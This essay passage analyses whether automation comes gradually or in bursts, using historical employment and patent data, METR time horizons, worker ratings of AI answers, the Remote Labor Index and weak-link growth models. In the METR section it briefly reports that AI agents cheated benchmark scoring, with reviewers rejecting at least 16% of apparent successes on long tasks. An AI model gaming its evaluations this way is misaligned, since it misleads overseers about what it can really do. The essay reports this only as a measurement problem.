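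Evidence from other countries also counts against the idea that recessions regularly set off waves of automation. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels (2017), in *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?*, examined 71 recessions in 17 developed countries. In recent recoveries, employment did not grow more slowly in industries that relied more on routine tasks or were more exposed to robots, as it should have if the idea were right.

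A downturn can even delay automation, since machines cost money. AT&T, for example, cut its investment in dial equipment during the Depression. The decade from 2000 to 2010 included two US recessions but had almost as little churn as the decades on either side. Recessions may concentrate the loss of routine jobs in a few bad years, but they have not produced a visible burst in the ten-year totals.

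### What patents add

Employment figures reflect both invention and adoption, while patents show more directly what inventors were working on. In *Technology and Labor Markets*, Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) measured how exposed US occupations were to new technology. They had a language model describe each occupation's tasks for every decade from 1850 to 2010, then compared these descriptions with the text of patents from the same period. They counted a task as exposed if its description closely resembled those patents.

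Occupations with greater average exposure tended to lose employment relative to others in later years. The loss was smaller when the exposure was concentrated in a few tasks, because workers could spend more time on their other tasks. For example, mechanical switching affected nearly everything a telephone operator did, while expense-report software affects only a small part of an academic economist's work. The results for 1880 to 1920 did not follow this pattern. Liu and colleagues note that the definitions of occupations changed in those years in ways the census classifications do not capture.

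The type of work exposed to new technology has changed over time. Before 1980, patents mainly resembled manual tasks, and afterwards they shifted towards cognitive ones. Tasks that involve dealing with other people had low exposure throughout. Until about the 1960s, occupations whose cognitive tasks were more exposed tended to gain employment, but later they tended to lose it.

This pattern fits the idea that technology reaches different kinds of work at different times. Slow adoption cannot easily explain it, because a patent records an invention whether or not employers use it. But the study compares occupations with one another and does not estimate what share of all tasks machines could do. It also relies on a language model's account of what people did at work as far back as 1850, and that account may contain errors or modern assumptions.

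### Wide spread or slow adoption?

Slow adoption can produce exactly the same record as a wide spread of difficulty. If difficulty is log-normal and compute grows at a constant rate, the dates on which machines become able to do each task follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ/g years. Suppose employers then take varying amounts of time to adopt the machines, with a standard deviation of τ years, and that these delays also follow a bell curve and do not depend on difficulty. The dates of actual automation have a standard deviation of:

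√((σ/g)² + τ²) years

If compute doubles every two years and every task has the same delay, a spread of σ = 7 in task difficulty produces a 20-year spread in automation dates. A difficulty spread of only 0.7, with delays that vary by 20 years, gives almost exactly the same figure. Automation follows the S-curve of the earlier worked example in both cases, so no one could distinguish them using a record of when machines took over tasks.

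Delays that vary this much are plausible. The dial network grew from 32% in 1930 to 60% in 1940, which implies that delays had a standard deviation of about 14 years for one task, mostly within one company. If compute doubled every two years, differences in difficulty alone would produce such a gradual change only if σ were about 5. Electricity also spread slowly. According to Deming and colleagues, only half of US factory capacity used it by the early 1920s, some forty years after Edison's light bulb.

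The best historical evidence for a wide spread in task difficulty comes from factories and patents, not from the smooth trend. In the 1890s, factories that already used powered machinery still did half of their tasks without it, and over the following century patents moved from manual to cognitive work. Both findings suggest that tasks differ in difficulty, but they don't show how much difficulty varies within a large category such as office work, where the data on task lengths point to a fairly narrow spread.

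The two explanations lead to different forecasts if employers begin to adopt new technology faster. If the standard deviation of the delays fell from 20 years to two, automation would still peak at about two percentage points a year with a spread of 7, but at about 14 with a spread of 0.7. With the smaller spread, the backlog could clear even faster if machines could already do much of the work. Feigenbaum and Gross argue that adoption is slow mainly where a task is closely tied to many others, as call switching was. They expect far fewer obstacles where a machine can take over a task without changes to the work around it, as washing machines did in laundries.

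## Are AI systems now gaining tasks gradually or in bursts?

Historical records reflect both what machines could do and how quickly employers adopted them. Tests of AI systems measure only ability, so they come closer to measuring Hanson's difficulty thresholds. Two large sets of tests appear to conflict. In METR's tests of software work, success falls steeply as tasks get longer, so each improvement takes models from mostly failing to mostly succeeding on tasks within a fairly narrow range of lengths. In ratings by thousands of US workers, task length matters much less, and models improve gradually on both short and long tasks.

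### METR's time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a stated probability, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Kwa and colleagues proposed the measure in March 2025 because it was unclear what AI benchmark scores meant in terms of human work. The time horizon describes a task's difficulty rather than how long the model spends on it, and AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete successfully.

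METR gives each model a set of tools and six attempts at every task. A program scores the results, and reviewers look for attempts that cheated the scoring. METR then fits a logistic curve to the model's chance of success against the logarithm of the time a human takes to do the task, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The table shows how quickly this length has grown. METR published the first four estimates in January 2026, and Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives the fifth in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

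| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

From 2019 to 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled every 196 days. For models since 2023, the doubling time is 165 days on METR's earlier set of tasks and 131 days on its current set, so part of the apparent speedup comes from the choice of tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the estimate had barely changed by October 2026, at about 129 days.

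Progress in early 2026 still surprised people who knew the trend well. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, and Opus 4.6 reached about half of that within weeks.

The newest time horizons are hard to measure because models now fail very few of the test tasks. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and warned that its tasks give unreliable results above 16 hours. Cheating also makes measurement harder. Metavert reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours. If the horizon had kept doubling every 131 days from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, it would be about 60 hours by December 2026, but this extrapolates from an uncertain starting point.

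METR responded by adding harder tests, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

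The doubling time is better established than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could still be biased if METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks. Choices in the statistical model can also shift the horizons. In a March note, METR (2026) found that capping task length at eight hours would lower the 50% horizons by 10 to 15%.

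Between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizon also crossed the range from 2 to 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI hardly rises. This could explain some of the faster growth since 2023, but not all of it, because the horizon grew more than fivefold in the nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when it was already above that range.

### Thousands of ratings by workers

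A growing time horizon does not show what share of tasks AI can do. Matthias Mertens and colleagues at the research group MIT FutureTech examined that share more directly in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. In a "crashing wave", models jump from almost always failing to almost always succeeding on a narrow set of tasks. In a "rising tide", they improve a little on a broad range of tasks at once.

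The study used 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. Five models answered each of the 12,078 O*NET examples described earlier, in at most 700 words. A person in the United States with at least six months' experience in the occupation then rated the five answers without being told that AI had written them. After discarding unreliable responses, the researchers had 60,845 ratings.

Raters scored each answer from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would see it. A score of 7 meant the answer met the minimum requirements and needed no edits, 8 meant it was as good as an average worker's, and 9 meant it was better. Mertens and colleagues used 7 as the pass mark for automation. Across all models, 60% of answers passed, 49.7% scored at least 8 and 27% scored 9.

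Longer tasks were only slightly harder for the models. At a pass rate of 60%, making tasks ten times as long lowered the rate by about 6.6 percentage points. The best models passed about 60% of 90-minute tasks in the second quarter of 2024 and just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. For tasks lasting between 5 minutes and 24 hours, the pass rate rose by 7.9 to 10 percentage points a year.

Pass rates also rose by similar amounts across most groups of occupations when newer models replaced older ones. Average pass rates ranged from 49.8% for legal tasks to 69% for the written parts of installation, maintenance and repair.

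Models with more than 100 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) beat smaller ones mainly on short tasks, while newer models beat older ones by about the same amount on tasks of every length. For Hanson's argument, this suggests that the tide rose through better training methods, better data or more training compute, as well as through larger models.

### How a doubling every 2.7 months becomes ten points a year

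Mertens and colleagues also calculated that the length of task models could do at a fixed pass rate doubled every 2.7 months, much faster than METR's horizon did. This doubling and the gain of only 8 to 10 points a year describe the same improvement, though they seem to conflict.

The link is the log-odds of success, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Log-odds are 0 at a success rate of 50%, about 0.4 at 60% and 1.4 at 80%. For the best models, Mertens and colleagues estimated:

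log-odds = 0.44 + 0.41 × (years since January 2023) − 0.31 × log₁₀(task length in minutes)

Doubling the length of a task adds 0.30 to its base-ten logarithm, so it lowers the log-odds by 0.31 × 0.30, or about 0.093. Newer models raise the log-odds by 0.41 a year, which offsets a doubling in 0.093/0.41 years, or 2.7 months. The slope for all 41 models together is slightly flatter, at −0.27, and would give a doubling time of about 2.4 months with the same yearly improvement.

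For a task of fixed length, the yearly gain in the success rate p is:

yearly gain = 0.41 × p(1 − p)

This comes to 9.9 percentage points at a success rate of 60% and 8.6 at 70%. Over a year, the length of task that models can do at a given success rate grows about 22-fold, while the success rate on any given task rises by about 10 percentage points. The rise is this small because the equation uses the logarithm of task length, so a tenfold increase in length corresponds to a difference of only about 7 percentage points.

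Hanson's mechanism works the same way, with compute in place of length. These ratings are the clearest measured case of exponential progress producing nearly linear gains. But the trend for the best models rests on only 15 months of data, during which success rose from about 60% to 70%, and almost any S-curve looks straight over such a small part of its range. The equation also assumes steady improvement in log-odds. Separate estimates for each quarter agree with that assumption but are too imprecise to rule out moderate acceleration.

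The comparison also shows why a short doubling time can be misleading. Feasible task length doubled every 1.6 months at the strictest standard, a score of 9, and every 2.7 months at the pass mark. Yet failures fell more slowly at the strictest standard, taking 3.2 to 4.5 years to halve instead of 2.2 to 2.8. The curve for that standard is flatter, so a small rise in success makes much longer tasks feasible. If the curve were perfectly flat, any improvement would make the feasible length infinite. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates.

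If the trend continues, they expect the best models to pass 88 to 97% of these tasks by 2030, depending on task length. They regard this as an upper bound, because growth in compute and improvements in algorithms may slow.

### Why is METR's curve steeper?

Mertens and colleagues re-estimated the slope using Kwa and colleagues' data. They got −1.08, about four times as steep as their own slope. The table combines each slope with the matching growth in task length. The last three columns follow from the equation above.

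| Data | Change in log-odds for a tenfold longer task | Yearly growth in length at a fixed success rate | Yearly gain at 50% success | Time from 16% to 84% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker ratings, best models | −0.31 | 22-fold | 10 points | 8 years |
| METR, doubling in 196 days | −1.08 | 3.6-fold | 15 points | 5.5 years |
| METR, doubling in 131 days | −1.08 | 7-fold | 23 points | 3.7 years |

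METR's time horizon grows more slowly than the task length in the worker ratings, but success on a given task rises faster in METR's tests. Comparing their doubling times would therefore give the wrong answer about which set of tests shows faster automation.

Mertens and colleagues tested several explanations for the difference in slope. METR includes tasks that take people only seconds, and models almost always succeed at these, which could steepen its curve. Leaving out the shortest tasks barely changed METR's slope, which became −0.99. Errors in the reported task lengths could flatten the curve in the worker ratings, but the typical error would have to be 5.5-fold to account for the whole gap. Combining results from different models could also flatten it, but the curves for individual models were mostly no steeper.

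Their preferred explanation is that METR's tasks are mostly software problems with definite solutions, while many O*NET tasks are open-ended. But the subject matter alone does not explain much, because the slope for computer and mathematical occupations in their data is −0.29, almost the same as for all occupations together.

The form of the test may matter more. Mertens and colleagues suggest that the slope depends on how many steps in a task must succeed one after another. A METR agent works through such steps itself, and an early mistake can ruin the later steps. In the worker ratings, the model gets a short, self-contained prompt and replies once. The raters said computer and mathematical tasks take people 20 hours on average, but a 700-word reply can hardly contain that much software work. Some raters may have reported how long the whole task takes in their job when the model had done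 only a small part of it.

Such a mistake would affect long tasks most. The test for a 5.5-fold error assumes that errors are random, so it does not rule out this mistake. Inconsistent scoring could also flatten the curve. If a fifth of the ratings were coin tosses, true success rates of 10% and 90% would appear as 18% and 82%. But carelessness does not seem to be the main cause, because the slope was the same for raters who passed every attention check and those who failed one.

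METR's tests, by contrast, are cleaner than most real work, and METR has found that success drops substantially when people judge the whole result. The steep curve is probably a better guide to long projects that an agent must carry out from start to finish, and the flat one to short written answers. Neither set of tests covers enough of the economy to show which kind of work is more common. The worker ratings also include no model newer than August 2025, so they cannot show whether performance kept improving at the same speed in 2026.

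### How quickly would most tasks pass?

Suppose difficulty depends only on task length, and a model always succeeds at tasks shorter than its time horizon and always fails at longer ones. The office tasks in OpenAI's GDPval have a spread of about 1.0 in the natural log of their length, so the middle 68% of them cover roughly a 7.8-fold range. Those tasks would all become automatable over about 13 months if the horizon doubled every 131 days, or about 19 months if it doubled every 196 days.

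Real success curves are less sharp, which stretches out the process. A model succeeds at some tasks above its horizon and fails at some below it, as if each task had a hidden difficulty besides its length. If this hidden difficulty follows a logistic curve and does not depend on length, the combined spread is:

√(σ² + (4.18/s)²)

Here σ is the spread of task lengths and s is the steepness of the success curve, the fall in log-odds for a tenfold longer task. The number 4.18 converts the steepness into a standard deviation in natural logarithms. With METR's steepness of 1.08, the combined spread is about 4, compared with 1 for length alone, and AI systems take about four to six years to get through the middle 68% of tasks. With the steepness of 0.31 from the worker ratings, the combined spread is almost 14, and they take about eight years, even though the feasible length grows much faster in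 this case.

The spread of 14 is in human working time, so it may not give Hanson the wide distribution that his argument needs. AI has been covering human working time at more than one power of ten a year, while compute that doubles every two years takes more than six years to grow tenfold. Eight years for the middle 68% of tasks is also much shorter than the forty years in the earlier worked example.

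If the hidden difficulty is a lasting property of each task, such as unusual tools or an ambiguous goal, a 60% success rate means that the model can do 60% of tasks, and the rest will follow gradually. If it is luck, the model has a 60% chance on every task. METR's results show both. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

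If luck mostly determines whether AI succeeds at a task, even a rising tide can produce a burst of automation. Suppose employers hand over a type of task once AI succeeds at it 80% of the time, and that this success rate depends only on the task's length. According to the equation for the best models, 30-minute tasks would have reached 80% in mid-2026, and 25-hour tasks would reach it in September 2027. Four fifths of the examples in the worker ratings fall between these lengths, so they would reach 80% within about 15 months of each other.

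Such a burst is unlikely in practice, because task length explains less than 1% of the variation in whether answers passed. Tasks of the same length probably differ a lot in difficulty, though differences between raters also explain some of the variation. Each rater saw only one answer per model to a given example, so the ratings don't show whether an answer failed because the task was consistently hard or by chance.

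### The Remote Labor Index

Results from freelance work point to much faster change. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025 in a paper of the same name. It tests AI agents on real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and measures how often the agent's work is at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%.

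If project difficulty is log-normal, the best score's rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months is a move from z = −1.96 to z = −0.22, or about 1.7 spreads. This figure is calculated from the two published scores and does not appear in either source. By comparison, compute in the earlier worked example takes twenty years to cross one spread.

The Remote Labor Index has risen at close to the speed a sharp threshold would produce. With METR's doubling times and a spread of 1.0 in task length, thirteen months of progress would cover between 1.4 and 2.0 spreads. At the same rate, the best score on the index would reach 84% in about nine more months. In log-odds, the index rose more than seven times as fast as success in the worker ratings.

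Part of this difference may come from scoring whole projects, since a client rejects a project if any important part of it is bad. Suppose a project has ten parts, each with the same independent chance of success. If the share of acceptable projects rises from 2.5% to 41.3%, the share of acceptable parts rises only from 69% to 92%. Steady progress on tasks can therefore produce a burst in finished projects, as it can in whole jobs. Even so, success on the parts in this example would have risen about three and a half times as fast in log-odds as success in the worker ratings.

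The choice of projects also affects the speed. A benchmark on which AI first scores 2.5% contains very little work that machines could already do, so it leaves out the lower part of Hanson's distribution. Progress through the remaining projects can then be fast even if difficulty varies enormously across all work.

The index is good evidence that a burst can happen within one kind of work, because the projects were real and paid for, and AI's results were judged against a professional's. But the 41.3% score covers only freelance projects, which have a brief and a result that can be sent over the internet. They leave out physical work and most of what employees do through long relationships with colleagues and customers, so the score doesn't measure the share of remote work that AI can do, let alone the share of all work. Progress also came partly in steps. In Anthropic's table, Claude Opus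 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both score about 21%, so a single new model nearly doubled the best score.

### Progress on everyday work

AI companies' records of their own research show slower progress than the Remote Labor Index. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern" able to do some well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days (*Research acceleration*, 2026). Doing some of these tasks does not mean doing most of them reliably, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents now complete 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours.

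*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such records with time horizons extrapolated from METR's tests. For the best models in September 2026, the extrapolation gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. Naam's central estimate for real work is about 12 minutes at OpenAI (133 times shorter) and about 9 minutes at Google (177 times shorter). Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict.

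These figures are strong evidence that METR's horizon does not measure the length of ordinary work that AI can do reliably, but they are weaker evidence about the underlying trend. The 26.7 hours was converted from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, rather than measured by METR. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that no agent could complete. If a tenth of a company's requests were impossible, an agent would need to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall.

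OpenAI's figures allow a rough check on the dispute about slopes. If the 12-minute and 46% figures describe similar agents, success falls from 80% to 46% when tasks become about 14 times as long. That slope of about −1.3 is slightly steeper than METR's and much steeper than the −0.31 in the worker ratings, so the steep curve is probably not just a product of METR's artificial tasks.

A task's difficulty depends on the type of work as well as its length. According to Udinmwen, agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference (running models after training). With METR's slope, that gap is equivalent to a more than hundredfold difference in task length. Length alone therefore understates how widely difficulty varies, even within one company's research.

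Work that depends on judgment seems to be further up the difficulty scale. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

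One likely reason is how developers train models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works best when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and much of programming. It is harder to use when success is vague or takes months to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Tasks with checkable answers may therefore become automatable around the same time, and tasks that need judgment later.

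The delay between groups depends on how far apart their horizons are. METR found similar exponential trends in several fields, but with different horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several powers of ten. If one field's horizon is 1,000 times as long as another's and both double every 131 to 196 days, the second field reaches the same horizon about three and a half to five and a half years after the first. Across several such fields, the total number of tasks AI can do could grow fairly steadily, even if each field changed as quickly as scores on the Remote Labor Index.

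## Does steady automation of tasks mean steady growth and wages?

Machines can take over tasks at a steady pace without output or wages growing steadily. Employers automate a task only when it saves them money. How much total output then rises depends on the tasks people still do, because most production requires many different tasks at once.

### When does automation pay?

In the model of the Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (*Past Automation and Future A.I.*, 2026), a firm automates a task once a dollar spent on machines gets more of it done than a dollar spent on wages. Rising wages can therefore cause automation even when machines don't improve.

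Svanberg and colleagues (2024) made an early estimate of how much cost holds automation back in *Beyond AI Exposure*. They compared the cost of computer-vision systems with the wages US firms pay for visual tasks. Automation would have saved money on tasks that made up only 23% of those wages. Small firms had the most trouble recovering the fixed cost. A bakery with five bakers, for example, would save about $14,000 a year by automating visual checks of its ingredients, less than the system would cost.

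That estimate is for systems built to do one task. General-purpose models change the calculation because developers can spread the cost of training one system over a vast number of copies, as *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) points out. The 23% is probably too low for office work today, but it may still be a reasonable estimate for robots that need separate training for each task.

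Running costs also matter. Epoch AI's model *GATE* measures AI labour on a task in "digital workers", the number of people needed to do the same amount of work. In the model, the compute needed per digital worker rises exponentially with the task's difficulty. A system that falls somewhat short of a task's training requirement can still do the task by using more compute while it runs. Machines may therefore be able to do a difficult task at high cost some time before they can do it cheaply.

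Differences in cost spread automation out over time, much as differences in difficulty do. Suppose the value of automating a task, relative to its fixed costs, is log-normally distributed with spread v and does not depend on difficulty. The dates at which automation pays then have a combined spread of √(σ² + v²), where σ is the spread in difficulty. With σ = 2.5, in the middle of the rough range for digital tasks, and v = 2, the combined spread is 3.2. If compute doubles every two years, this wider spread lowers the peak gain from 5.5 to 4.3 percentage points a year. Cost slows automation in this example, but far too little to produce Hanson's slow pace.

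Coordination costs can also cause small bursts of automation. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models firms that let AI carry out several neighbouring steps as one chain. Dividing work between people has coordination costs, so if AI already does the steps on either side of a given step, a firm may give AI that step too, even if a human would do it better. In this model, improvements in AI quality have non-linear effects on productivity.

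Fortune (2026) reports that Pascual Restrepo, the Yale economist whose growth model Bara extended, expects that most human work will not be automated because it is not important enough to be worth automating. If he is right, the automated share of tasks could level off well below 100% without holding back growth, since the remaining work would add little to output.

### Tasks that depend on one another

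A building firm with unlimited bricks still needs bricklayers. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, ε, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When ε is below 1, every task is essential, and even an infinite amount of some tasks gives only a finite amount of output. Jones and Tonetti call the scarce tasks "weak links".

The standard formula combines the amounts of all tasks, y, into total output:

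output = [average of y^((ε−1)/ε)]^(ε/(ε−1))

At ε = 0.5, this is the harmonic mean, which is one divided by the average of 1/y. If people do one unit of every task, output is 1. If machines then supply unlimited amounts of half the tasks, 1/y falls to zero for those tasks, so the average halves and output doubles.

Output rises further if the displaced workers move to the other half of the tasks. Each remaining task then gets twice as much labour, which doubles output again, to four times its starting level. In general, when people move freely and machines produce without limit, the ceiling on output relative to its starting level is:

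ceiling = (1 − automated share)^(−1/(1−ε))

If displaced workers can't move, the exponent is −ε/(1−ε) instead. *GATE* lets users choose between these two extremes. The table shows how much they differ.

| Automated share | ε = 0.5, workers move | ε = 0.5, workers can't move | ε = 0.3, workers move | ε = 0.3, workers can't move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 2 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 80% | 25 | 5 | 10 | 2.0 |
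| 90% | 100 | 10 | 27 | 2.7 |
| 95% | 400 | 20 | 72 | 3.6 |
| 99% | 10,000 | 100 | 720 | 7.2 |

Each equal step in automation raises the ceiling by more than the last. With ε = 0.5 and mobile workers, automating the first 10% of tasks raises the ceiling to 1.2 times its starting level, while going from 80% to 90% raises it from 25 to 100 times that level.

Much of the apparent conflict between optimistic and pessimistic estimates comes from whether they assume that inputs can move freely or not at all. Erdil and Besiroglu's example, in which automating 90% of tasks raises output 100-fold, assumes that the economy can move its remaining inputs freely. In their best-known examples, Jones and Tonetti assume that nothing moves. They calculate that infinitely productive software would raise US output by about 2% if ε is 0.5, because software accounts for about 2% of the economy. Infinite productivity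 in all cognitive work, which they put at a third of output, would raise output by less than a fifth if ε is 0.3.

In the second example, the people who did the cognitive work produce nothing afterwards. If they moved to the remaining work, the gain could be as much as 78%. That is still modest given infinite productivity in a third of the economy, so weak links matter even when workers are mobile.

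Estimates of ε differ, and economists usually measure it between capital and labour rather than between tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the United States. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, the mean in a review of many earlier estimates. They argue that the value for capital and labour is an upper limit on the value for tasks, because firms can also replace labour by automating more tasks. This is a good reason to prefer a value near the low end. But these estimates all come from economies in which people still did much of the essential work, so they may not hold close to full automation.

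### Which kind of steady automation gives steady growth?

Taking the logarithm of the ceiling with mobile workers and following it over time gives a simple rule:

growth rate of the ceiling ≈ removal rate / (1 − ε)

Growth is therefore steady only if machines take over a constant share of the *remaining* human tasks each year. If they take over a constant share of the original tasks, as in Hanson's argument, growth speeds up. For example, if ε = 0.5 and machines take over 1% of the original tasks each year, the ceiling rises by 2% in the first year, 4% a year once half the tasks are automated, and 23% a year once 90% are.

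The shape of the difficulty distribution therefore matters more for growth than for the automated share. With a Pareto distribution, a removal rate of 1% a year and ε = 0.5, the ceiling rises by 2% a year indefinitely. In this business-as-usual scenario, Korinek and Suh find that output and wages keep rising at about the same rate as in advanced economies over the past century.

With a log-normal distribution, growth speeds up. In the earlier example with σ = 7, the ceiling grows by about 3% a year at z = −1, 8% at z = 0 and 15% at z = 1.

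Acceleration is sharpest in *GATE*, where the automated share of tasks rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. In the earlier example, where that share rises 2.7 points a year, the ceiling rises about 11% a year when half the tasks are automated and 54% a year when 90% are. Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual economy could have the same growth in compute and never accelerate, because there is no upper limit on how difficult its tasks can be.

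Output in *GATE* grows more slowly than this ceiling because the simulated economy must divide its compute between training and running AI, and it pays extra to expand its capital quickly. Users can slow growth further by including an input in fixed supply, such as land. The basic version speeds growth up by having a planner with perfect foresight make all the decisions, which leaves out most of the obstacles that slowed automation in the past. Epoch AI also leaves out the creation of new tasks and technological progress unrelated to AI. The model is better suited to comparing assumptions than to forecasting growth.

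### What does past automation add up to?

Jones and Tonetti have tried to measure the automated share of a fixed set of tasks, which the O*NET ratings could not measure. They asked OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI tool that searches and summarises sources, to list 100 to 150 essential tasks for each of several US industries and for private business as a whole. Each task had to be one that people could do in principle and that existed in 1950 as well as today. Deep Research then judged how far machines had taken over each task in each decade.

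For private business, the automated share was 33% in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. The average yearly gain fell from 0.9 percentage points in the first period to 0.7 in the second and 0.4 in the third. The removal rate, which is the percentage of the remaining non-automated share that is automated each year, hardly changed, at 1.6%, 1.9% and 1.7%.

If these figures are right, past automation was steady in the Pareto sense, not Hanson's. Fitting a log-normal distribution to the first and last figures anyway, assuming compute doubles every two years, gives a spread of about 19, or more than eight powers of ten. That is far wider than the data on task lengths suggest, but it also reflects slow adoption and the mechanical obstacles to automation.

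The removal rate also fits the growth record. At ε = 0.3, removing 1.7% of the remaining tasks a year raises the ceiling by about 2.4% a year. Jones and Tonetti estimate that productivity per worker, adjusted for labour's share of income, rose by 2.3% a year. The match is partly built into their method, because they attribute any growth that automation does not explain to other causes. But the estimated contribution of those causes is close to zero, which is a substantive result if the AI judged the tasks well.

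#### Why switching to machines adds nothing by itself

Firms in this model switch a task to machines exactly when the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards. Machines keep getting better at the task, while people improve slowly or not at all. Jones and Tonetti write productivity growth as:

productivity growth = baseline growth + capital's share of income × (machine improvement − human improvement)

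"Productivity" here means total factor productivity, the output that growth in capital and labour does not explain. One estimate for US private business since 1950 is that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. Capital's average share of income was 35%, so this difference added almost 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Baseline growth was about −0.1% a year, which brought total productivity growth to 1.2% a year.

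One estimate of automation's contribution freezes the set of automated tasks at its 1950 level and lets machines improve as they really did. In this scenario, annual productivity growth is one percentage point, or 87%, lower. Better machines make the automated tasks so cheap that hardly any income goes to those tasks, while the tasks still done by people limit output. Similarly, chips hold about 50 million times more transistors than in the 1970s, but computers' share of US business income fell from about 4.3% in the late 1990s to 3.0%.

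In *A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change*, Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu (2022) describe a "tug of war" in which better machines reduce capital's share of income and newly automated tasks increase it, so growth can remain balanced. By Jones and Tonetti's figures, labour's share fell only from 65% to 58% between 1950 and 2023, while the automated share rose by 48 percentage points. Hanson's bet on labour's share of income was therefore a weak test of how much machines had taken over.

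The freezing experiment depends heavily on the AI's judgement of past automation. If the true removal rate were half as high, the estimated advantage of machines would fall from at least 3.6 points a year to at least 0.1. The result also depends on ε. The loss is 57% of productivity growth at ε = 0.1 and 134% at ε = 0.5, and the second figure would mean that productivity had declined. Jones and Tonetti also assume that firms first automate tasks that use more labour than average. They justify this with Moravec's paradox, which Narayanan argues no one has tested.

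### How far will weak links slow growth?

Jones and Tonetti simulate the future in two ways. In the first, machines everywhere keep improving at the rate seen in private business since 1950. In the second, they improve as fast as in the computer industry, where the advantage over people was 9.5 points a year. In both, automation also speeds up research, which produces better machines.

If past trends continue, economic growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be without the acceleration. If progress matches the computer industry's rate, growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026), a set of slides for a talk in May, shows growth on the faster path reaching 13%.

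Each simulation has three possible endings. If machines eventually take over every task, growth explodes. If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls towards 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. In the intermediate case, the share of tasks done by people shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, and growth still explodes in the faster simulation. In the slower simulation, the three paths are indistinguishable for about 75 years. Decades of steady growth would therefore be very weak evidence about whether the last tasks can be automated.

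The historical rate of automation may be a poor guide to the next few decades. In the worker ratings discussed earlier, AI's success on mostly written tasks rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year, much faster than the 1.7% of remaining tasks that machines took over each year in the past. But even very fast progress on mostly written tasks would leave physical and personal work as weak links. Jones and Tonetti give rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class as examples of work that people may do for several more decades.

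Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) disputes this last assumption. The blogger expects AI to exceed human productivity by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires, and expects growth of 30% a year or more by 2040. Once machines can do the scarce tasks too, a low ε would tie output to other scarce inputs, such as energy, rather than to the supply of people.

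This is a sound objection to treating ε as the main cause of slow growth. The economy could have strong weak links and still grow very fast if machines soon took over all of them. The predicted date of that takeover is much harder to defend. Bayesian Investor argues that robot software now mainly needs more compute and data, and that ordinary engineering can solve the remaining hardware problems. Yet in Rivière and Denain's February 2026 ratings, most handling and assembly work by robots is still at the laboratory stage.

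### Does a constant pace still end in an explosion?

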